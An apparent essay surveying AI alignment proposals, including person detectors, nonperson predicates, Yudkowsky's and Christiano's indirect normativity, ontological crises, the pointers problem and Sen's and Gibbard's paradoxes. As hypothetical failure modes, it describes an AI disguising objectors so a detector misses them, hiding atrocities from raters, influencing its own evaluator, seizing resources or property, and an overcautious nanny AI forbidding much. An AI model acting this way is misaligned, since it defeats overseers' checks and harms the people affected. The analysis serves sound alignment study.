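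It makes more sense to use two definitions, a broad one for those the AI must not harm and a narrower one for those who decide. Dmytry's claim about dolphins is right for the broad definition. cousin_it's worry about complexity applies mostly to the narrow one, where errors in either direction are serious.

### Searching for mistakes

A recogniser that wrongly accepted only one non-person in a billion would be excellent for a car. But an AI that used it to compare a trillion possible arrangements of matter would find about a thousand of its errors, like the false smiles in Hibbard's design. If the errors are independent, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, where p is the error rate and N is the number of arrangements. That chance is practically 100% here, and it would still be 63% if the recogniser wrongly accepted only one arrangement in a trillion. Keeping it to 1% would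 require an error rate of about one in 100 trillion, and confirming that rate by random testing would take around 300 trillion examples without a mistake.

What the AI does with these errors depends on its goal. If it tries to maximise the number of satisfied people, it will search the thousand for whichever takes the fewest resources to build and is easiest to please. The ideal candidate would be a thing the size of a grain of sand that counts as a person and always chooses sand. Broadening the definition makes this worse because it gives the AI more things to choose from.

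Dmytry saw the danger in the case of paperclips. A clever machine looks for the easiest thing that fits its goal. Told to make things that hold papers together, it might find that a single distant atom can do so under the right conditions, and stop there. He thought friendly AI would escape the problem because it "doesn't have to create persons". Its definition of a person would need to sort only the things that exist, not everything that could exist.

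This is a good answer if designers build it into the goal. An AI that serves only the people alive on the day it starts gains nothing by manufacturing new ones. But the designers then have to decide how the goal treats children born the next day, and if it includes new people, the AI has a reason to influence who they are. Other proposals pick out people without describing them at all, which would leave less for a search to exploit.

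Fixing the list of people doesn't protect anyone the AI could hide from the recogniser. Suppose an AI may build a dam only if every person in the valley agrees, and it identifies people with a detector like the one the Belgian researchers fooled. It could spend years persuading the last few objectors, or it could give them patterned jumpers that stop the detector from recognising them as people. A broader definition of a person would make real people harder to miss, but it would also make it easier for the AI to find things that wrongly count as people, so no single setting prevents both errors.

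How much the calculation matters depends on how hard the AI searches. A waiter robot that meets 50 people an evening will probably never encounter its detector's one-in-a-billion error. Uber's cars weren't searching either, but they were bound to meet a rare case over some 50,000 trips, and on one of those trips a car came upon a woman pushing a bicycle across the road at night.

### Models that might be people

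An AI could also make people by accident, a possibility Yudkowsky raised in *Nonperson Predicates* (2008). An AI that lives among humans will try to predict them, and the most accurate model of a person may be a simulation so detailed that it is a person too. If asked who it was, a good enough model of Yudkowsky would give his name and say it was conscious, for much the same reasons as he does. To find the best model, an AI might try millions or even trillions of them and delete the ones that predicted badly, killing any that were people.

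He proposed a test called a nonperson predicate. It must return 1 for anything that is a person, and may return either 0 or 1 for anything that isn't. Only a 0 is therefore conclusive, and it proves that a model is safe to run. Designers could combine several such tests and clear any model that got a 0 from at least one of them. They could start with quick tests that clear models of weather and traffic, and save the difficult tests for models of human beings.

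This is a broad definition in Dmytry's sense, because it allows false alarms but not misses. It is easy to write a useless test that meets it. A test that always answers 1 never misses a person, but it also prevents the AI from modelling anything. Yudkowsky admitted that he had no test that did better than trivial ones. Combining tests doesn't relax the requirement on each, because a single test that wrongly clears a person is enough to cause harm.

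A reader asked why designers have to solve this themselves instead of leaving such hard questions to the AI. Someone answered in the comments that the AI would have to work out what consciousness is without simulating anything conscious. Another reader pointed out that the AI could still reason abstractly about the forbidden models without running them. That seems a useful refinement, though somebody would have to decide how detailed abstract reasoning can get before it amounts to a simulation.

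The worry depends on the assumptions that a computer program can be a person, which some philosophers deny, and that predicting people well requires a simulation with an inner life. Language models already predict much of what people say, and nobody knows whether they experience anything when they do. Yudkowsky argued that nobody should run trillions of detailed models of people while only guessing whether those models are people themselves.

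If he is right, we have another reason to let people decide. An AI that chooses people's dinners for them has to predict their reactions as accurately as it can. If it asks them what they want instead, it can use a much cruder model of them and doesn't need to simulate them.

### Who counts, and who chooses

A commenter under *Nonperson Predicates* thought the line between people and everything else is fairly sharp at present because so few things fall in between. The exceptions included chimpanzees, people frozen after death in the hope of revival, Terri Schiavo and, jokingly, babies aged exactly one year, two months and five days. Another commenter asked whether personhood might be a matter of degree. The line may be sharp today more because intermediate cases are rare than because the concept is clear. If so, new technology could blur it quickly.

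Small children are people by almost any definition, but letting them decide everything would be neglect. A three-year-old allowed to choose every meal would probably choose cake. The law lets parents decide most things for their children until a fixed age, usually 18. Judgment develops gradually, but a fixed age is easy to check and hard to argue with, and an AI could adopt one for the same reasons. So an AI told to let people decide needs an age limit and a rule about parents before it can follow that instruction in even a single household.

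A patient in a coma can't tell the AI what she wants. In an assistance game, her behaviour provides no evidence either, so the machine relies on whatever its designers assumed about people in general. An AI that maximises her empowerment does worse, because someone who can't act has 0 bits of empowerment whatever the AI does. Unless it expects her to recover, it has no reason to keep her warm. Doctors and courts use the patient's earlier wishes, relatives or a guardian, and sometimes a judgment of what would be best for her. Designers could copy those rules, but relatives may disagree about what the patient would have wanted, as Schiavo's husband and parents did.

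Counting anyone who can express a choice would not avoid these difficulties. That test would exclude the patient and the newborn baby but include every chatbot, since a language model can generate statements of preference as fluently as a person.

An uploaded mind, a program that reproduces a particular person's brain in enough detail to think and remember as they did, would make the problem more serious. Nobody has made one. If somebody did, and the upload pleaded not to be switched off, it would be hard to explain why it should lose the original person's protection because it runs on silicon. Voting raises a separate problem, because uploads can be copied. If one upload doubled 33 times, its copies would outnumber everyone on Earth. Under a rule of equal votes, whoever owned the most computers could win every decision. Giving all the copies one shared vote would prevent this, but it would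 be unfair to copies that had lived apart for 20 years and come to disagree.

Nobody knows whether AI systems have moral status. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom and Yudkowsky, 2011) treated this as a question for AI ethics, along with the harm that machines might do. The question of moral status has since become a practical one. In 2024 Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and several colleagues argued that in the near future some AI systems may realistically become conscious, or capable of acting on their own goals in a morally significant way, and that companies should start assessing their systems for signs of this. Anthropic's constitution for Claude treats the model's moral status as an open question.

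Language models learn from text in which people describe their feelings, and developers then train them in how to talk about themselves, so a model's statements about whether it is conscious are weak evidence. Precaution is reasonable when it requires little sacrifice, as with not abusing a system for fun. It is a much weaker argument for giving that system a vote, because that vote would dilute other people's votes.

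Before an AI can let people vote on who should count as a person, it needs a list of voters, and the result may depend on who is on that list. One practical advantage of starting with the humans alive today is that they can admit others later, as many countries extended the vote to women, whereas a majority of newly admitted digital minds would be unlikely to vote itself out again. The disadvantage is that anyone left off the list has to rely on the goodwill of those on it, as women in most of those countries did for a long time.

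## Referring to people without describing them: Yudkowsky's and Christiano's proposals

Designers might not need to build a detector of people into an AI's goal. They could instead define the goal in terms of somebody's considered judgement and leave the AI to work out what that judgement would be. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this indirect normativity. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* gives the example of an AI whose values are whatever a rational agent would value under idealised conditions.

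Yudkowsky proposed the best-known version in 2004, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, wrote a more precise one in 2012. Dmytry wanted people to make their own choices about food and looks, whereas these two proposals refer to the choices people would make after far more thought than anyone has time for. Yudkowsky and Christiano therefore have to define how people would do that thinking, as well as which people they mean.

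### What Fred would want

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, starts with Fred, who must pick one of two boxes. Fred asks for box A because he guesses that it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. His decision is box A, but in another sense he wants box B, since he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. Yudkowsky calls this Fred's volition. To serve it, an AI needs a procedure that uses what the AI knows about Fred's mind and the boxes to work out what he would choose.

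For humanity as a whole, the procedure makes four changes to the people it models:

- They know more, as Fred does once he learns where the diamond is.
- They think faster. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might, after another week's thought, see a way to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear.
- They are more like the people they wish they were. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and would be horrified by his decision if the hatred faded. His volition then doesn't include the murder.
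- They have grown up further together, because people form their views by living and arguing with others, and not "alone in a padded cell".

The result resembles a reflective equilibrium for all of humanity. It could be simple or complicated, and the designers wouldn't need to know which.

Yudkowsky also describes three ways an extrapolation can be unreliable. "Spread" means the outcome is hard to predict. "Muddle" means the person's wants conflict, as with someone who won't want a banana if he gets one but will complain if he doesn't. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. Fred would accept the point about the diamond at once, but he might find the conclusions of a much wiser Fred incomprehensible.

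### Where people agree and where they don't

The AI would act where many people's volitions strongly agree and few strongly disagree, which is what "coherent" means in the proposal's name. Unlike in a majority vote, a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity could outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%.

The AI would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today can understand. Yudkowsky thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

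Where humanity's future depends on decisions people haven't made yet, the AI should keep the options open. If the whole extrapolation is too chaotic, it should call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down rather than guess.

Yudkowsky changed part of this scheme before he finished the essay. He came to see the extrapolation as only a first program, which would work out what program humanity would want and then replace itself with that. He worried that any rules about compromise in the first program would be almost impossible to remove, because people would have to compromise about removing them.

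Yudkowsky hoped that, if people chose to go on living under the extrapolation, it would set a few background rules that anyone could learn, and not optimise every detail of their lives. People would then choose their own dinner, as Dmytry wanted. But they would have that freedom only if an idealised humanity agreed to it, and it might not.

An alternative is to extrapolate each person separately and give everyone their own wish. Yudkowsky objected that someone must first decide who counts as an individual and how the wishes interact, and that nobody could ever revise that decision under such a system. He also doubted that it would work for babies. A six-month-old's mind contains no plan to become an adult, so a literal extrapolation might produce a very advanced baby.

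### Why he preferred this to a list

Yudkowsky offered the proposal as an answer to the complexity of human values. For illustration, he imagines a person's utility function as a sum of 245 parts, one for each psychological drive. Even if designers wrote down ten moral principles that, against all expectation, reproduced the first ten parts correctly, the AI would still ignore the other 235. An AI that refers to people's minds takes in all 245 parts without anyone listing them, because every drive that affects people's judgements also affects the extrapolation.

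His second reason, which would hold even if human values were simple, was that the programmers might be morally wrong without knowing it, as most people were about slavery. An AI given the programmers' own principles would keep their mistakes, but it could correct them if its goal referred instead to what people would conclude after more thought. Wei Dai's doubts about whether values stay complex under reflection weaken only the first reason.

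Yudkowsky didn't think this made the programmers neutral. As he put it, "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision."

### One person with unlimited time

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* describes what the AI should aim at but doesn't give a formula. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, set out to write a goal as precise as a piece of mathematics. At cousin_it's request he also introduced it on LessWrong, in *Formalizing Value Extrapolation*, where readers went through it in detail. The definition has three steps:

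1. Record data about one person's brain. Let H be the mathematical model of a brain that best explains the data, out of all possible models.
2. Let T be an imaginary setting that contains a computer with unlimited speed and memory. Put H in T. H can run any program, simulate other people and take as long as it likes.
3. When H has finished, it produces a number, U. The AI's only goal is to make U as high as possible.

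The third step can influence the AI's behaviour even though H and T are imaginary and the AI can't reach them. H can use the unlimited computer to simulate the AI, see how it behaves, and give a high number if the behaviour is good. An AI that aims for a high number therefore has a reason to behave in ways H would approve of. H could even reward the AI for replacing itself with a better system.

Nobody needs to build H or T, because the definition only has to refer to them, just as a will can refer to "my eldest grandchild" before any grandchildren are born. Christiano proposed this roundabout goal because he thought humanity might soon have to give a powerful AI some goal, and he wanted to leave the difficult philosophy to someone "on a more relaxed schedule".

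The goal contains no tastes in food. H knows its own tastes and can learn other people's by simulating those people or by rewarding the AI for asking them. The goal also contains no general test for what counts as a person. It picks out one person through a recording, and H decides who else matters.

### Short to write, impossible to compute

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares Christiano's definition with "the number of primes less than 2 to the power of 2¹⁰⁰". That phrase defines exactly one number, and a short program could count the primes given enough time. But the answer has about 10³⁰ binary digits, too many for all the world's computers to store.

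People still know a lot about this number. By the prime number theorem, about one in every 8.8 × 10²⁹ numbers below that limit is prime, and the estimate is extremely accurate. Mathematicians got it by reasoning about primes in general, without counting them. Christiano hoped that an AI would learn about U the same way, by reasoning about what a person in H's position would probably conclude.

Christiano's definition may be impossible to compute in principle. If "best explains" means the shortest program that reproduces the data, no general method can find it, because some programs run forever and no method can identify all of them in advance. He also wanted H to be free to run computations of any length, which makes it hard to guard against a program that never stops.

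So the AI has to act on estimates, possibly for its whole existence. Christiano argued that rough estimates would be enough to prevent the worst behaviour. People can already tell that H would probably object to torture, so an AI that reasons as well as people do can too, and will avoid torture from the start.

One reader responded with a variation in which the designers replace the brain data with a cryptographic hash, a short string that anyone can calculate from the data but nobody can practically turn back into the data. The definition then begins with a search for the data that match the hash. It still picks out the same person, and people who know where the hash came from can still predict that H would dislike torture. But the AI can't predict this from the definition alone, so it may be unable to reason about U as well as its designers can.

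Christiano's side replied that the AI could use people's models of one another, or ask people directly. The reader wondered what it would ask, since nobody has a formal definition of torture to put in the question. The original reply looks stronger now than it did in 2012, because language models acquire detailed models of people from text before anyone gives them a goal. The AI would still have to discover that the H in its definition refers to one of the people it has read about.

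Until it did, it might be dangerous. Other readers feared that it would gather resources first and learn its values later, or convert the planet into computers to get a better estimate of U.

### Counting what the goal must state

Neither proposal mentions food, but both leave their designers a good deal to specify:

| What the designers must state | Yudkowsky's proposal | Christiano's proposal |
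|---|---|---|
| Whose judgement counts | Everyone alive at the start | One person |
| How to find them | From models of their minds, which the AI makes | From recorded data and a rule for choosing the model that fits |
| What reflection is allowed | The four changes | Anything H does in T |
| How to settle disagreements | By strength and clarity of agreement, at first | H decides |
| What comes out | A new program | A number |

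Yudkowsky summarizes his proposal in 47 words, but like "make me a nice dinner", the summary is short only for a reader who already knows what the words mean. He thought it would be hopeless to write the procedure as an ordinary computer program, and that the designers would have to teach it to an AI that was already intelligent.

The length of Christiano's definition can be estimated only roughly. A mathematical description of an unlimited computer can be very short, so most of the length is in the recording of a person's brain. If that recording takes up a terabyte, it is nearly twice as long as a list of everyone's exact ranking of 100 dishes, which needs 540 gigabytes. But for 10,000 dishes the list would need about 120 terabytes, while the recording would stay the same size. The recording also covers music, friendship, justice and whatever else the person cares about, and a scanner could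 make it without anyone answering questions about food.

A shorter goal isn't always better. The hash could shrink a terabyte of data to a few hundred bits, but the goal would then be useless because the AI would no longer have any clues about the person. cousin_it and Dmytry argued about how many bits the goal needs. When the goal refers to a person instead of describing them, it matters more whether the AI can identify that person.

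The designers must also decide how much of the person to include. If H is only a brain, it may remember the taste of coriander but can't taste a new dish unless T supplies the right nerve signals. Hunger depends on the gut and hormones, so a model without them might come to see eating as a strange habit and advise the AI accordingly.

### Finding the wrong process

The data may pick out something other than the person. Many models could reproduce a recording, including a model of the scanner that made it, or one that reproduces the measured blood flow but leaves out the thoughts. Such a model might match the person throughout the recording and then behave unlike any person in T, which is unlike anywhere the person has been. Yudkowsky's story about the tanks and the weather illustrates the same problem.

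Designers can reduce the risk by making more recordings in more varied situations, and by testing candidate models on recordings they held back. But they can't test a model in T, because T doesn't exist.

The shortest explanation of the data might also be a universe together with the position of one brain in it. Specifying a position to the nearest litre and second, anywhere in the observable universe since the Big Bang, takes only about 340 bits. That would be fine if the universe were ours, but short programs can generate other universes too. In 2016 Christiano himself argued that intelligent beings in some of them might arrange to be the simplest explanation of data like ours, so that they could influence anyone who relied on that explanation. This sounds far-fetched, but the definition refers to all possible programs, including any that generate such universes.

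Another objection is that the AI might influence H. If H thinks about the AI while deciding on a number, the AI could gain by being the kind of system that leads H to choose an easy goal. One commenter suggested that T should take no input from the AI, and that H shouldn't simulate it. That would remove the influence, but Christiano's H needs some way to judge the AI's conduct. The commenters expected H to work out how to do this safely before trying it, which places a lot of trust in H.

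### When the AI's picture of the world changes

Even a goal that refers to the right thing may stop making sense when the AI learns more. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) considers an AI that must keep a region at a certain temperature, which its designers have defined by the movement of atoms. The AI then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms aren't fundamental or even clearly defined, so its goal refers to things that its new model may not contain. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, because an ontology is a model of what exists.

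He proposes translating each state of the new model into states of the old one, then scoring it with the old utility function. A program searches for the translation that lets each model predict the other's behaviour as accurately as possible. It compares what the two models predict the AI will see and what they predict will happen after each action.

De Blanc tried this on a corridor. The AI believes that the corridor has four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Then it learns that there are five cells. The best translation in ten runs of the program was this:

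| Cell in the five-cell corridor | Matching cell in the four-cell corridor |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

The AI therefore goes to the new right-hand end, as most people would expect. The result is less obvious for other goals. An AI that wanted to stand in the third of the four cells would now choose the fourth of the five. This keeps its distance from the right-hand end but not from the left, though nobody told it which distance mattered.

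De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and published it mainly to get other people to work on the problem. It works only for models with a limited number of states and would take too much computation for large ones. He also considers giving the AI a goal about its own sensations, which stay the same when its model of physics changes. He rejects this because designers care about the world, and the AI might tamper with whatever produces the sensations.

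A goal that described diners as arrangements of atoms would be vulnerable to such a crisis. Yudkowsky's proposal would be too, if the AI had to find human minds after its understanding of the world had changed. Christiano's definition is safer. The recording is a string of numbers, and H and T are mathematical objects, so they mean the same thing whatever physicists discover. But the more abstract the definition is, the harder it may be for the AI to see how H relates to the people around it.

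### Ghosts and other things people care about

The AI's model of the world will also differ from people's models. John Wentworth described the resulting difficulty in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). People care about things they can't observe. Someone may want strangers on another continent to be happy, and will never find out whether they are. A diner who pays extra for free-range eggs wants the hens to have been outdoors, not just to see a reassuring label.

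An AI could try to learn such values by showing people pictures of possible worlds and asking which they prefer. In Wentworth's example, one world contains a genocide, but most of the pictures don't show it. People give that world a good score unless they see a news photograph of a mass grave, so the AI may learn to keep genocides out of the news. To avoid this, it has to serve what people care about, not their impression of it.

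But some of what people care about doesn't exist. For example, a woman might put out a bowl of soup every Sunday for her late grandmother to enjoy. If the AI uses the woman's model of the world, it will make soup for the grandmother as if she could enjoy it, and will also adopt the woman's other mistakes. If it uses its own model, it will find no grandmother to please and may throw the soup away. Wentworth thinks an AI can't escape this dilemma until someone can say which things in the world, if any, correspond to the things in a person's head.

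At least some concepts match something in the world. Trees, for example, are a real pattern, and an alien who had examined one tree could use it to predict others. But Wentworth argues that even when a concept matches something, nobody has a good way to say what that thing is.

The two proposals handle the soup example rather well because they leave the translation of values to the person who holds them. An idealised version of the woman would learn what the AI knows about ghosts and then decide what she had wanted. She might give up the soup, or she might find that it had always been a way of remembering. No rule for matching one model to another could settle that without consulting her. The proposals therefore avoid the pointers problem for her values, but the AI still has to identify the woman herself, which raises the same problem.

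### Does the wiser person still speak for the diner?

After a thousand years of thought, a woman might decide that the soup she now enjoys is a waste of time. Yudkowsky saw this danger and advised people not to extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond what the friend would readily accept. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, they should accept the friend's answer. Yudkowsky allowed the AI to extrapolate further, because people might otherwise use it to destroy themselves.

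He was also sure that even a good extrapolation would include something that horrified us, just as much of modern life would horrify people from 1800. So horror alone can't show that the extrapolation has gone wrong. He considered appointing a Last Judge, a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no, with the power to stop the AI but not to steer it.

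Yudkowsky admitted that the outcome might deserve to be rejected. If 80% of people turned out to be selfish even after extrapolation, they might vote to exclude the other 20%. He refused to prevent this with a list of rights, because he expected to get at least three out of ten wrong.

Christiano's H is a single person, and a reader suggested that anyone shut in a box for a hundred years to answer a moral question would go mad or give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that H would have unlimited computing power and would probably start by creating pleasant surroundings and a community to work with. Others thought this made the problem worse, because H could create endless pleasures and never answer the question, and small early choices about the surroundings could lead to very different conclusions.

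H would also realize that it was hypothetical. Christiano conceded that in H's place he would change his mind about how much hypothetical people matter. Another reader pointed out that if H is even slightly selfish, it might tell the AI to look after simulated people like itself instead of us.

The four changes don't remove the influence of surroundings either. A commenter under *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart*, which presents a later formal proposal, suspected that people's moral views depend heavily on the status games they play with others. Some of those games reward people for refusing to change their minds. An extrapolation that includes social life has to include some status games, and somebody must choose which ones.

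These objections are much stronger for some decisions than for others. Almost everyone would accept correction about which box has the diamond or which mushroom is poisonous, but few would let a stranger order their dinner because they might one day become that stranger.

### What Yudkowsky and Christiano wrote later

In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed getting around the complexity of values by having the AI's goal refer to people. He still regards this as roughly the right thing to do with a superintelligence that people could align perfectly, but in Arbital's entry on the subject he advised against trying it with the first powerful AI anyone builds. In a 2022 essay he went further and called it unworkable as a first attempt, because even the indirect version is too complex to teach.

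Christiano says his definition was, as far as he knows, the first precisely specified goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible results if an AI pursued it without restriction. But he doesn't consider it an adequate way to control AI.

He later gave two reasons for replacing it. An AI might be clever enough to gain power but unable to reason about such an abstract definition. And people as unlike us as H might reach conclusions that are bad, or at least different from ours.

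The version he and his colleagues published in 2021 refers to people living in the real world under the AI's protection. People today can pass a decision to slightly better-informed people a little later, who can pass it on again. The AI has to predict what the people at the end of the chain would say about their own future. These predictions should be easier for the AI, since anything that seeks power has to predict the world and its people anyway.

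Christiano saw a flaw in this version too. The people at the end of the chain might discover that something had gone wrong long before, but they might keep quiet about it. If they reported it, the AI would choose a different future, in which they would never exist.

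## When one person's choice concerns another: Gibbard's marriage example

An AI can usually let people choose their own food, because nobody else has to eat it. Sexual attractiveness, cousin_it's other example, involves a second person. If Edwin is attracted to Angelina, an AI can't let him alone decide whether they become a couple, because she has to decide too. So an AI that lets people decide needs a rule about who decides what.

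The short rule "both must agree" covers all 499,500 possible couples in a village of 1,000 adults without any information about who likes whom. Only the villagers need to know that. But villagers also have wishes about other people's marriages, and an AI that tries to respect all of these wishes can run into a contradiction.

### Sen's theorem

The economist Amartya Sen discovered the contradiction. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, starts from the idea that people who want pink walls should be able to have them, even if most of their neighbours would rather see white ones. Suppose a rule picks one outcome for a whole group. Sen wanted the rule to meet these conditions:

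- It works for every possible combination of preferences.
- At least two people have one private choice each. If the colour of your walls is your choice and you prefer pink, the rule never picks white when it could have picked the same outcome with pink walls.
- If everybody prefers one available outcome to another, the rule never picks the one they like less. Economists call this the Pareto principle.

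Sen proved that no rule can meet all of these conditions. The result is surprising because the conditions are so weak. A liberal would want everyone to have many private choices, but Sen required only that two people have one each.

Even dinner can cause the problem. Vera would rather eat beans than steak, but she cares more about getting Max to eat beans. Max would rather eat steak, but he cares more about getting Vera to try one. They rank the possible dinners like this:

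| Dinner | Vera's ranking | Max's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Both eat beans | 1st | 4th |
| Vera eats steak, Max eats beans | 2nd | 2nd |
| Vera eats beans, Max eats steak | 3rd | 3rd |
| Both eat steak | 4th | 1st |

If each orders for themselves, Vera eats beans and Max eats steak, which is the third row. But both prefer the second row, in which each eats the food they like less. Sen's conditions rule out all four dinners: unanimity excludes the third row, Vera's right to choose her own food excludes the second and fourth, and Max's right excludes the first.

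If Vera and Max cared only about their own plates, there would be no conflict. The theorem shows that the conditions are incompatible for some preferences, not all. But an AI that serves billions of people will meet many with preferences like Vera's and Max's.

### Edwin, Angelina and the judge

The philosopher Allan Gibbard published a famous example of the same conflict in 1974. Barrett, Petron-Brunel and Salles (2004), in *A new approach to rights in social choice theory which incorporates utilitarianism*, trace it to Gilbert and Sullivan's operetta *Trial by Jury*, in which Edwin breaks his promise to marry Angelina and she takes him to court. In Gibbard's version, the judge is willing to marry her, and the other two have these preferences:

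| | Angelina | Edwin |
|---|---|---|
| Best | She marries Edwin | Both stay single |
| Middle | She marries the judge | She marries Edwin |
| Worst | Both stay single | She marries the judge |

Edwin doesn't want to marry, but he would rather marry Angelina than see her happily married to someone else.

Whether Angelina marries the judge is up to her and the judge. She prefers marrying him to staying single, so her right puts that marriage above her and Edwin both staying single. Edwin may refuse to marry and prefers to stay single, so his right puts both staying single above his marriage to Angelina. Both of them prefer marrying each other to her marrying the judge, so unanimity puts their marriage above hers to the judge. These rankings form a cycle, in which her marriage to the judge beats both staying single, both staying single beats her marriage to Edwin, and her marriage to Edwin beats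 her marriage to the judge.

An AI with a utility function can't follow all three of these rankings. It would have to give the judge a higher number than staying single, staying single a higher number than Edwin, and Edwin a higher number than the judge. No numbers can do that, so even an AI with a perfect record of everyone's tastes would need a rule for breaking the circle.

### Ways out of the circle

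Gibbard's own answer was that people sometimes waive their rights. Karni (1976), in *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics*, describes this as a system of rights consistent with unanimity. Edwin can insist on staying single, but then Angelina will marry the judge, which he likes even less than marrying her himself. So he gives up the right and they marry. Angelina gives up nothing, because staying single is her worst outcome.

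An AI could apply this rule by telling Edwin about the judge and asking whether he still wants to insist. It could also act on a prediction of his answer, but then it would be deciding for him. In the dinner example, the rule has the odd result that Vera and Max both waive their rights, and the AI serves each of them the dish the other likes. Once Max has started on his beans, Vera would rather have beans too, so the AI might have to hold her to the bargain.

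Another way out is to treat rights as permitted actions rather than rankings of outcomes. Gotoh, Suzumura and Yoshihara (2003) describe the marriage this way in *On the Libertarian Assignment of Individual Rights*. In a traditional town, Edwin and the judge each decide whether to propose, without knowing what the other will do. Angelina then accepts a proposal or stays single. If Edwin expects the judge to propose, Edwin proposes too, and Angelina accepts Edwin. The AI only has to make sure that nobody marries without consent, so it doesn't need to rank the marriages.

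This suits a machine that follows rules about its own conduct, such as the waiter robot that serves what the guest orders. But even such a machine can affect the result. If Edwin wrongly believes that the judge won't propose, he stays silent and Angelina marries the judge. An AI that knows the judge's plans therefore influences who marries whom, whether it tells Edwin or keeps quiet.

Defining rights as permitted actions doesn't guarantee that unanimous preferences are respected either. Vera and Max are both free to order what they like, and they end up with a dinner that both like less than another. Gotoh and colleagues point out that several versions of Sen's paradox survive when rights take this form. They also quote Sen's reply that society still has to decide which actions to permit, and that the same conflict returns in that decision.

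The third way out is to drop unanimity. Angelina then marries the judge, as she does in the operetta, although both she and Edwin would rather she married him. A milder version ignores only preferences with bad motives. Barrett and colleagues cite an argument by the economist Julian Blau that society might discount Edwin's wish to marry because of his reason for it. To apply this, an AI would have to know why people want things. It would also have to judge which reasons are bad, which goes well beyond letting people decide.

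Dropping unanimity sounds worse than it is, because people can agree by accident. *A liberal paradox for judgment aggregation* extends Sen's result from preferences to beliefs. It shows that a group that lets different experts settle different questions may have to reject something they all believe. Suppose a chef knows that a sauce contains nuts but thinks the guest has no allergy, while the guest's doctor knows about the allergy but thinks the sauce has no nuts. Both believe the sauce is safe for the guest. An AI that trusts each of them on their own subject will correctly conclude that it isn't.

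Edwin and Angelina can marry if people may waive their rights, or if rights are defined as permitted actions. If the unanimity requirement is dropped instead, she marries the judge. So designers who agree that people should decide can still build machines that lead to different marriages.

### Law instead of shared values

The economist Robin Hanson thinks people worry too much about what robots will want. He wrote *Prefer Law To Values* in 2009, after a workshop where about two dozen experts mostly agreed that future robots must have the right values. He asks readers to imagine having to move to another country. They would look for one where their skills were in demand, good things were cheap and nobody robbed them. They would hardly check how its people answer surveys about values.

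Hanson applies the same test to robots. While robots are about as capable as people, the best ones to have around are productive and obey the law. Once robots are vastly more capable, humans will be like pensioners who have retired abroad. They will have little to sell, but they can live comfortably on their savings if the robots respect property. Hanson mentions tastes in food only once in the essay, when he says it would be slightly better to have neighbours who share yours, because local shops would then stock more of what you like.

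In most countries, the law already treats marriage as a matter of permitted actions. Both partners must consent, and a jealous former fiancé has no veto. An AI that followed such a law could leave the decision to Edwin, Angelina and the judge.

One commenter objected that if engineers can make robots value obedience to the law, they can give them other values as well. That's true, but the law, unlike those other values, is already written down and has courts to interpret it. Another commenter asked what would happen if the robots wanted to turn everything into paperclips, and thought laws would help only if they stopped anyone from gathering too much power.

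It is unclear why very powerful machines would go on obeying the law. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* considers when they would gain by taking people's property. At first glance, they gain if the property's value to them, minus what they lose by stealing it, exceeds the value of anything the owner might produce with it. Suppose a field is worth 100 to a machine, the machine would lose 20 by stealing it, and the farmer's crops are worth 10 to the machine. The machine then gains by stealing. But if the theft also weakens a law that protects the machine's own property, the loss might rise from 20 to 200, and the machine would leave the field alone.

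Hanson relies on this when he hopes that robots will use the same law among themselves as with people. In *Seek Peace, Not Values* he adds that humans have learned to keep peace with strangers through trade, contracts, law and treaties, which require only that the strangers are similar enough to use them. But machines could keep one law for themselves and another for humans, as slave-owning societies did when they carefully protected their citizens' property and counted enslaved people as part of it.

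### An AI that prevents disasters

Stuart Armstrong, who with Mindermann proved the theorem about cake, sketched a more limited goal in an online discussion. He doubted that an AI with power over humanity should have the same utility function as humans, even if humans had one. He suggested that it might be enough to have a "nanny AI", which would make reasonable efforts to stop humanity from building dangerous AIs, dying out or losing its technology, and would otherwise leave people alone.

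The person he was arguing with replied that nobody should want this, because if you care about U, a superintelligence that maximises U will almost certainly give you more of it than one that maximises anything else. This is a good argument for one person who can write down U, but nobody can, and Edwin's U differs from Angelina's. Each would vote for their own and against the other's, and both might accept the nanny as a second choice.

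The nanny AI needs no information about tastes and has no reason to influence who marries whom. But it wouldn't protect Angelina. In the operetta, Edwin argues that if the court forces him to marry her, he will beat her whenever he is drunk. The beatings wouldn't threaten humanity's survival, so Armstrong's AI would leave them to the police. People would be about as safe from one another as they are now, so in many places they still wouldn't be very safe.

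The sketch is also short partly because it is vague. Almost any new technology could be dangerous if misused, so an overcautious AI might forbid a great deal. The AI must also be able to recognise humans to know whether humanity has died out, so cousin_it's objection applies here too.

### Voting during training

Developers of language models already combine many people's preferences, usually without calling it voting. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) refers to a "hidden ballot in the loss function" (the loss function is the formula whose value training tries to minimize). Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the usual formula resembles a voting rule called the Borda count. If the model that learns from people's ratings could give every answer its own score and had unlimited data, it would rank answers by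 their Borda scores, meaning how often people prefer each answer to another picked at random.

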